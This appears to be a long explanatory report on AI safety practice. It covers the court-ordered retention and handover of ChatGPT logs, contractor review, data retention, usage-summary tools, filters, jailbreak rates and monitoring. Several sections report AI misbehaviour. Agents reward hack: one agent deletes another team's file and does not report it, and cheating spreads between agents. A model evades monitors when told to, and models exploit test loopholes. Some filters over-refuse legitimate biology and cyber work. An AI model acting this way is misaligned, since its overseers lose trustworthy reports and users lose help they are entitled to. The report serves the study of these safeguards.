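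The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their models. Other news organisations brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it repeated their articles to users.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order affected free and paying consumers, small teams and most API customers. When these users deleted a chat, OpenAI could no longer erase it within the usual 30 days. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers, or API customers whose prompts OpenAI had agreed never to store.

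The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs as of 26 September 2025, with some exceptions. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to a list of websites, many of them obscure news sites.

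A court can override a promise to delete chats after 30 days. Sam Altman made a similar point about people's most sensitive chats in an interview quoted in *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT* (Smith, 2025): "we could be required to produce that".

### The order to hand over 20 million chats

The news organisations also wanted to read the logs. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million and finally accepted 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI began removing names and other identifying details. In October 2025, it offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the plaintiffs' articles, but they insisted on all 20 million.

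In its appeal, OpenAI (2025) argued that removing names doesn't make a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status any less private. The users had no part in the case and no chance to object. The plaintiffs and their expert had estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were relevant to the copying claims. OpenAI also complained that Wang had protected the Times's own chat logs from the same treatment.

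The Times replied that "No ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*.

Wang ordered the full handover in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) gives the reasons. The sample was a small part of OpenAI's tens of billions of logs, the company was removing identifying details, and a court order restricted how the plaintiffs could use the data. Even unrelated conversations might help OpenAI show that its copying was "fair use", which American law allows without permission. OpenAI had compared its users to people whose phones had been tapped, but Stein answered that they "voluntarily submitted their communications", as National Law Review reported.

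OpenAI was right that removing names is not enough. A person who mentions a rare illness, a small town and a recent divorce may be easy to recognise. But the plaintiffs had good reason not to rely on a search run by OpenAI, since they couldn't have checked what it missed. Restricting who could read the chats probably protected users more than removing names did. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), only the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and technical consultants would have access.

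Removing private details from so much text also proved difficult. In a later motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) said OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with over 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. They alleged that OpenAI had kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order and so had to replace more than a million conversations in the agreed sample. They also alleged that by June 2023 it had assembled 78 million conversations, with personal details removed, for its own tests. OpenAI replied in August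 that the news organisations had misrepresented events and were objecting to routine practice, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

In November, both sides were still waiting for a ruling on fair use, the main dispute, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). By July, the Times had spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

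OpenAI still had the 20 million conversations, which were up to three years old, because it saves users' chat histories. Keeping abuse logs for less time would hardly have changed the handover, so the case is a weaker argument against safety logs than it may seem. The order to keep deleted chats is more relevant, because it required OpenAI to keep a temporary log indefinitely.

### Contractors who read chats

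Cox reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations (*Inside 'Project Lily'*, on the news site 404 Media). The contractors summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible answers. The aim is to improve the model, for example by making it flatter users less.

The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's past ChatGPT use, which can include where the person lives. OpenAI first runs the conversations through a model that removes personal information, but acknowledges that this model makes mistakes. Some users whose prompts Cox saw had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation to itself.

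This reading is separate from the search for misuse.

| | Review for abuse | Review for training |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find people who break the rules or may hurt someone | Improve the model's answers |
| Conversations | Mostly those that an automated system has flagged | Ordinary ones |
| Readers at OpenAI | A small team | Hundreds of contractors |
| Does the reader need to know which account it was? | Yes, in order to act | No |
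| Can a consumer opt out? | No | Yes, in ChatGPT's settings |

OpenAI could stop using contractors in this way and still catch about as much misuse. The main loss would be in model quality, though contractors also report any safety concerns they come across. The opt-out helps only people who know they need it, and a person who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their chats.

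Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it, too, uses human review to improve its models. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors on some projects may see "certain personal information", and that it limits what they see and tells them how to handle it.

### What the reading costs

Some of the people who make chatbots safer have had badly paid and upsetting jobs. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported on outsourced workers who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to train software to recognise them. These workers were helping to build a filter, not reviewing users' logs, but people who review flagged chats read about the same subjects and also know that a real person may be in danger.

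Better filtering can make this part of the job worse. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged about 10,000 harmless conversations a day and 90 dangerous ones, and a second model cleared most of the false flags. This saves a lot of money, but each reviewer sees far more dangerous conversations.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Hours of reading per day | Yearly cost at $30 an hour | Real cases per reviewer per day |
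|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 841 | $9.2 million | Fewer than 1 |
| With a second model that clears 98% of false flags | 23 | $256,000 | 21 |

At $2 an hour, the first arrangement would cost about $610,000 a year, which helps explain why companies send such work to poorer countries. With the second model, a provider could afford to pay reviewers well, give them counselling and limit each of them to two or three hours of reading a day. Even if the cost of reading tripled, it would stay under $800,000 a year.

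Review before use is often more expensive, because someone has to read every output. Suppose the hospital that sends 100,000 drafted replies a year has clinicians spend two minutes checking each one. That takes 3,333 hours, or $400,000 if a clinician's time costs $120 an hour. If they catch 1,400 of the 2,000 bad drafts, the hospital pays about $286 for each mistake it stops. That expense is easier to justify for a missed blood clot than for a wrong opening time.

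Checking also delays replies. A reply that is ready at noon, even a warning to go to hospital, may wait until the clinician is next free. The hospital can reduce the harm by using software to move urgent messages to the top of the queue, if the software can detect which ones are urgent.

### Storing less or storing more

The GDPR, the European data protection law, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Investigators would often like to collect more and keep it longer, since they can't know in advance which harmless-looking conversation will matter. Data protection law can also override the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs.

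The GDPR doesn't forbid logging for safety, but a company must be able to justify how much it stores. This is difficult when providers don't know how much misuse their monitoring stops. They could at least record the age of the log entries each investigation relied on. If investigators almost never needed anything older than three weeks, a 90-day log would be hard to defend. A provider that always deletes logs after 30 days can't learn this way what older records would have shown, so it would need to keep a small sample for longer.

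Keeping flagged conversations longer than ordinary ones, as Anthropic does, is a reasonable compromise, but it fails when a slow, careful project is never flagged. A provider could also keep a record of the account, the time and the classifier's scores after deleting the text, which would help it link accounts that behave alike.

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider processes a prompt and returns the answer but stores neither. OpenAI offers this to business customers by agreement, but not to ordinary ChatGPT users. It suits a law firm or a bank, because a court cannot then demand their clients' secrets from the provider. A court can still demand any copies the customer has kept.

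Filters can still block a prompt or an answer while the model runs. The provider still knows who the customer is, how it pays and how many requests it sends, and the customer can keep its own logs.

A provider that doesn't store conversations has nothing to read if the police call with a tip, and it can't piece together a project from requests that each looked harmless. It also can't properly examine a customer's complaint that the filter wrongly blocked a request unless the customer supplies the text. OpenAI's newer system sends the company only the category and severity of an alert, so the company can see some of what happens over time, but only the customer can read the conversations.

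In November 2025, OpenAI announced plans to encrypt consumers' ChatGPT messages so that even OpenAI couldn't read them. Automated systems would look for danger and pass only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small human team. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how those reviewers would open a chat that the company can't read. Giving them access would weaken the promise of privacy, but without it nobody could check the automated system's mistakes.

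### Summaries instead of conversations

A provider can also study how people use its model without having employees read individual chats. Anthropic introduced a tool for this, called Clio, in 2024. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group, such as "help with job applications". The tool discards groups that are too small, because a description of a few people's chats might identify them. Employees see only the descriptions of the remaining groups.

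Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation would. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although each conversation looked harmless.

Requiring a minimum group size protects privacy but also hides rare misuse. If the minimum were, say, 500 users, a group of five people working on a weapon would never appear in the results. Lowering it to five would reveal them, along with many small groups of innocent people. The provider also has to trace a suspicious group back to its users' accounts before it can ban anyone, which ends their anonymity. Such tools are therefore better for learning what kinds of misuse exist than for catching a particular person. Conversations can also still leak, because the provider has to store them at least until it has summarised them.

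### Open-weight models

None of these methods works for the developer of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The developer doesn't receive their prompts, so it can't flag conversations or ban users. It can release a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it. Users with some technical skill can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses requests. A cloud company could do some monitoring if users rent its computers to run the model, but people with powerful enough computers can run it themselves.

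Some American companies use such models because they are cheap and easy to customise. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied a lot on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service assistant.

Criminals have used open-weight models too. WormGPT, a chatbot advertised on criminal forums in 2023 for writing fraudulent emails, was reportedly based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. Evidence of such use usually comes from advertisements, seized computers or analysis of malicious software. Providers' threat reports contain many more cases involving ChatGPT and Claude, but this may only be because OpenAI and Anthropic have logs to search.

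A company that runs an open-weight model can still log everything its employees and customers do with it, as the European hospital could with Qwen3. It can also record an agent's commands, add filters and limit what the agent may change. But it has to pay for these controls itself, and it sees only its own traffic. The controls protect against a dishonest employee or an agent's mistakes, but not against a fraudster who runs the model at home and can switch off the log.

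## How do process controls compare with improving the model?

Improving the model usually removes more errors than adding human review, because reviewers often catch fewer than half of the errors. A model that refuses a request prevents misuse that a log would only record, but people who hide their purpose or keep trying still get answers. Each approach also improves the other, since providers study their logs to learn what to fix and use better models as monitors.

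### How often models are wrong

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives OpenAI's average hallucination rates for three models from the second half of 2025. AIGazine gives the share of the models' answers that contain at least one major error.

| Model | Average hallucination rate | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 7.3% |
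| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 5.8% |

The first rate fell by about a third from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, while the second fell by only a fifth and was higher for GPT-5.1 than for GPT-5. The second set of figures probably comes from tests in which the models could search the web, which lowers the rate.

Later models improved further. *OpenAI claims ChatGPT’s new default model hallucinates way less* (QuHarrison, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant hallucinated 52.5% less on high-stakes topics such as medicine and law in OpenAI's own tests. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) found a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. This rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Astra gave a false answer to about half of these and responded to most of the rest with an admission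 of ignorance. These admissions also help reviewers, because they are much easier to notice than fluent mistakes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra also made substantially fewer errors than Sol in conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing mistakes. Tests of this kind can overstate improvement, because a different model will probably do better on questions that a company's old models got wrong even if it is no more accurate overall.

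A newer model can be worse in some respects. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models and more often followed instructions to lie.

### How often models help with harm

According to Clifford, OpenAI cut rule-breaking responses by 82% in GPT-4, but users found a jailbreak within 24 hours of its release. Today's models are harder to trick, though none is immune. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical weapon at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures are 2.9% and 6.2%.

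Gray Swan holds public jailbreaking competitions. In the November 2026 round, attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant.

Making a model safer can also make it refuse more legitimate requests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related programming tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. A model can be safe without refusing too much, however. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 usually responded safely to harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models.

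### Agents that cheat

Some of the largest differences between models concern cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent cheats when it takes a shortcut that satisfies the test or the literal instruction without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

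Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, repeating each variant five times. The rates for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
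| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the first two models may be due to chance, but the gap between the first and the last is not. Reviewers would have to catch 98.7% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating to bring its rate down to GPT-6.2 Astra's. Even the transcriptionists who corrected dictated medical notes caught a smaller share of errors than that. A company that uses agents would probably reduce cheating far more by choosing a different model than by hiring reviewers.

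Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in the test. A company that runs one of these models itself may therefore need to supervise it more closely.

When several agents work together, catching one agent's cheat may not stop others from copying it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see each other's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Rejecting bad work but leaving it where other agents can read it may therefore spread the method. Removing it from the shared record might help, but a model that doesn't cheat avoids the problem.

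### Automated filters

Filters can improve quickly without any change to the main model. Anthropic has published results for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples that a model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding classifier filters reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

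People are a harder test than a fixed set of prompts because they learn from failure. In a week-long public demonstration, 339 participants spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Four people got answers to all eight, all in the last two days. One of them had a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all of the questions.

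The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal could learn this only by trying the answer out. In normal use, Anthropic could also change the filters and investigate people who kept setting them off, but it did neither that week. The filters would probably have lasted longer with monitoring.

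The second generation works in stages. A detector that uses very little compute reads the model's internal computations during every conversation. If something looks suspicious, a more powerful classifier examines the request and the answer together. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because the detector only passes conversations on and doesn't block them.

| | First generation (2025) | Second generation (2026) |
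|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused because of the filter | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | 19 | 5 |

The lower refusal rate matters at scale. With 10 million harmless requests a day, it would mean 5,000 wrongful refusals instead of 38,000.

The evidence for greater security is weaker. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts and no universal jailbreak. At the first generation's rate, testers would have found about four such weaknesses, so luck could explain much of the difference. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also reports that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

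Filters that cover more subjects interrupt more honest users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, its filters covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests these filters stop. Tech Jack Solutions reports that, according to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of long assignments, and nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in another company's tests. Biologists may therefore be interrupted far more often than the average suggests.

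Openness about filters can also make them less precise. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's apology for using safeguards that users couldn't see. Anthropic said visible safeguards were easier to work around, so keeping them secure would mean more false positives for a while.

### Can a model tell what a request is for?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that improving the model alone can't prevent most misuse, because the model lacks information about how people will use its answers. Their main example is phishing emails, which lead people to a malicious web page or attachment. An email about an urgent deadline with a link to click is an ordinary business email if the link is genuine, and a fraudster can ask for one without showing the model the page behind the link. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a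 model would have to refuse to write legitimate emails too.

They argued similarly that most of the questions a terrorist would need to ask to make a biological weapon concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse to assist with any bioengineering.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, work whether a person or a model wrote the email. They thought monitoring accounts was much easier than making the model safe. An investigator can look at hundreds of requests together, has time to think, and may already know of an attack that used the model's output. But Narayanan and Kapoor conceded there was no reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, and providers still haven't published how much misuse they catch.

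The argument is narrower than its title implies. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded material that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse images. They also applied the argument mainly to misuse, and accepted that studying models makes sense when people rely on wrong medical or legal advice. Whether a drug dose is correct doesn't depend on who asked for it, so in such cases the argument gives no reason to prefer human review to a more accurate model.

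Even for misuse, the argument is weaker than it was in 2024 because models now have access to more of the context. An agent that builds the web page, sends the emails and collects the passwords has the whole fraud in its context, while a chatbot that writes one email has very little of it. OpenAI's models can also receive notes about earlier conversations. The argument still applies to careful fraudsters, who are the hardest to catch, because they can divide the work among several accounts or providers.

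Refusals also have two advantages over monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor didn't give much weight. A refusal takes effect before any harm is done, while an investigation usually starts after the user has the answer. Refusals also work at any volume. If traffic doubles, the provider needs about twice as many people to read the flags, but the model refuses the additional requests without extra staff. But a successful jailbreak also works at any volume until the provider discovers it.

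Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others around it, and that blanket statements in favour of either don't help. This is a better rule. A model should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, because almost nobody has a good reason to ask. It should write the email about the deadline and leave monitoring and spam filters to deal with the few senders who are fraudsters.

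### Fewer errors or better reviewers?

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are wrong and reviewers catch a third of the errors. After review, 6.7% of outputs are still wrong. The company could switch to a model that makes half as many errors, or double the catch rate.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Wrong before review | Errors caught | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, current review | 10% | A third | 6.7% |
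| Current model, better review | 10% | Two thirds | 3.3% |
| Better model, current review | 5% | A third | 3.3% |
| Better model, less careful review | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| Better model, no review | 5% | None | 5% |

The two improvements are equally good only because the catch rate starts at a third. If *e* is the error rate and *c* the catch rate, then

errors left after halving the error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) ÷ 2

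errors left after doubling the catch rate = *e*(1 − 2*c*)

Suppose a model gets 10% of its outputs wrong. Halving that error rate has the same effect as doubling the share of errors that reviewers catch if they currently catch one third. If they catch only 10%, halving the error rate leaves 4.5% of outputs wrong and doubling the catch rate leaves 8%. If they catch 45%, the figures are 2.75% and 1%. Companies with poor reviewers should therefore look for a better model first, while those with fairly good reviewers may gain more by improving review.

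The better model without review also has a lower error rate than the current model with review, 5% compared with 6.7%. This would be true whenever reviewers catch fewer than half of the errors, as was the case for the doctors who checked AI-drafted replies. But review still removes some of the better model's errors, even if reviewers become less careful.

When reviewers become less careful, accuracy suffers more where review works well. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the current model's errors, so 1% of outputs are wrong after review. If they relax with the better model and catch only 80% of its errors, 1% of outputs are still wrong.

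A hospital usually can't retrain a model, but it can choose a different one. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the choice of model mattered more than giving a weaker model medical sources to search. Doubling the share of errors that reviewers catch is probably harder than switching models, since it may take more time per output, better tools and regular tests with planted errors.

### Do reviewers miss more when errors are rare?

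The fall in the catch rate from a third to 20% is a guess, but a reasonable one. In laboratory experiments, people searching pictures for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Biro and colleagues suspected a similar effect in the doctors they studied, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on.

Anthropic's result shows that people pay less attention after many harmless cases, but fatigue could also explain the drop in attention. A better test would give two groups of reviewers the same faulty drafts, mixed with a few sound drafts for one group and many for the other. Nobody appears to have published such a test for language models.

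OpenAI's tests of agents show that an additional check can help less once the model improves. OpenAI gave its agents office tasks with ambiguous instructions and many chances to go wrong, such as by leaking data or making a purchase without permission. Every task could be done safely. In some runs, the agent also received a rule for when to stop and ask the user for approval.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
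|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes without the approval rule | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Bad outcomes with the approval rule | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Share of bad outcomes the rule removed (calculated) | 57% | 12% |

Astra without the rule did better than Sol with it. The rule probably helped Astra less because Astra already avoided most of the mistakes the rule prevents. Astra's remaining mistakes may have been mostly cases where the agent didn't realise it should ask. Data leaks, for instance, were no less common with the rule.

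The approval rule still cut Astra's unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, which is worth a few interruptions if the agent can spend a lot of money. The result isn't evidence about human attention, because the rule depends on the agent to identify when approval is needed.

### What gets past both safeguards

Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and refuses 950. If monitoring flags half of the other 50, only 25 requests get past both safeguards.

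This assumes that monitoring would detect the 50 requests the model answered as reliably as any others. But the model may have answered them because they looked innocent, in which case they will probably look innocent to the monitor too. If monitoring flags only 10% of them, 45 go undetected.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Refused | Answered and flagged | Answered and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
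| Monitoring flags half of what the model answers | 950 | 25 | 25 |
| Monitoring flags a tenth of what the model answers | 950 | 5 | 45 |

In both cases, 50 people have an answer before anyone reads a flag. A model that refused 975 requests would halve that number.

Counting requests one at a time also makes monitoring look worse than it is, because it leaves out the warning signs in requests the model refused. If each attempt to get help with a chemical weapon had a 1.4% chance of succeeding, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider banned the account after ten attempts, the chance would be about 13%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so both figures are probably too low, but limiting the number of attempts clearly adds to the protection that the model's refusals provide.

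*Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reported that 15% to 50% of attacks on one AI agent also worked on different models. A filter built from a similar model may therefore miss some of the attacks that work on the model it protects.

Safeguards miss fewer of the same attacks when they use different evidence. Anthropic found that a detector monitoring Claude's internal computations and a classifier checking the text each caught attacks the other missed, so it combined them. Checks on payment details or request speed differ even more, since rewording a prompt doesn't affect them.

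A better model can be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules, but also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model's own alignment "the primary lever" against unwanted behaviour and monitoring an additional layer. OpenAI still monitors all customer use of Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

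### How logs improve the model

Providers need logs partly because testing before release has become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Records of ordinary use can reveal faults that these tests miss.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for these faults. If users' settings allow it, reasoning models search stored ChatGPT conversations for those in which the user becomes more frustrated or upset, then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models.

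In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup, and it wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake was hard to spot from the answer alone, but the user's next message made it obvious.

The method is less suited to errors that nobody notices. A person who believes a wrong drug dose has no reason to become upset. Sheahan reports that the models found some problems users seemed unaware of, but the search still starts with a change in the user's mood. The method also can't cover customers whose conversations OpenAI doesn't store.

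When searching the logs, GPT-5 found more real problems with fewer false alarms than OpenAI's older o3 and o1 models, so improving the model can also improve the search.

Information from past conversations can also help the model while someone is using it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs that a user might harm themselves or others. A model writes the notes, and ChatGPT receives them in later conversations if they are relevant to a serious danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

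In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% where the user might harm others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so an improvement of 52% could mean a rise from 20% safe responses to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%.

The summaries supply some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor thought a model would lack. If someone describes violent fantasies on Monday and asks an ordinary question about guns on Thursday, the model could answer the question more cautiously. But a user who opens a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, would presumably start without any summaries unless OpenAI linked the accounts.

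A mistaken summary can also carry over from one conversation to the next. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI found no meaningful loss of quality in everyday chats, but an inaccurate summary might still lead to worse responses for some users, such as a crime novelist.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users whom its systems flag as high-risk. This lets the company act on a suspicion without banning anyone, and makes jailbreaking harder for the people most likely to attempt it. However, a toxicologist who sets off the classifier every week could get worse answers without knowing they had been restricted, and so couldn't appeal.
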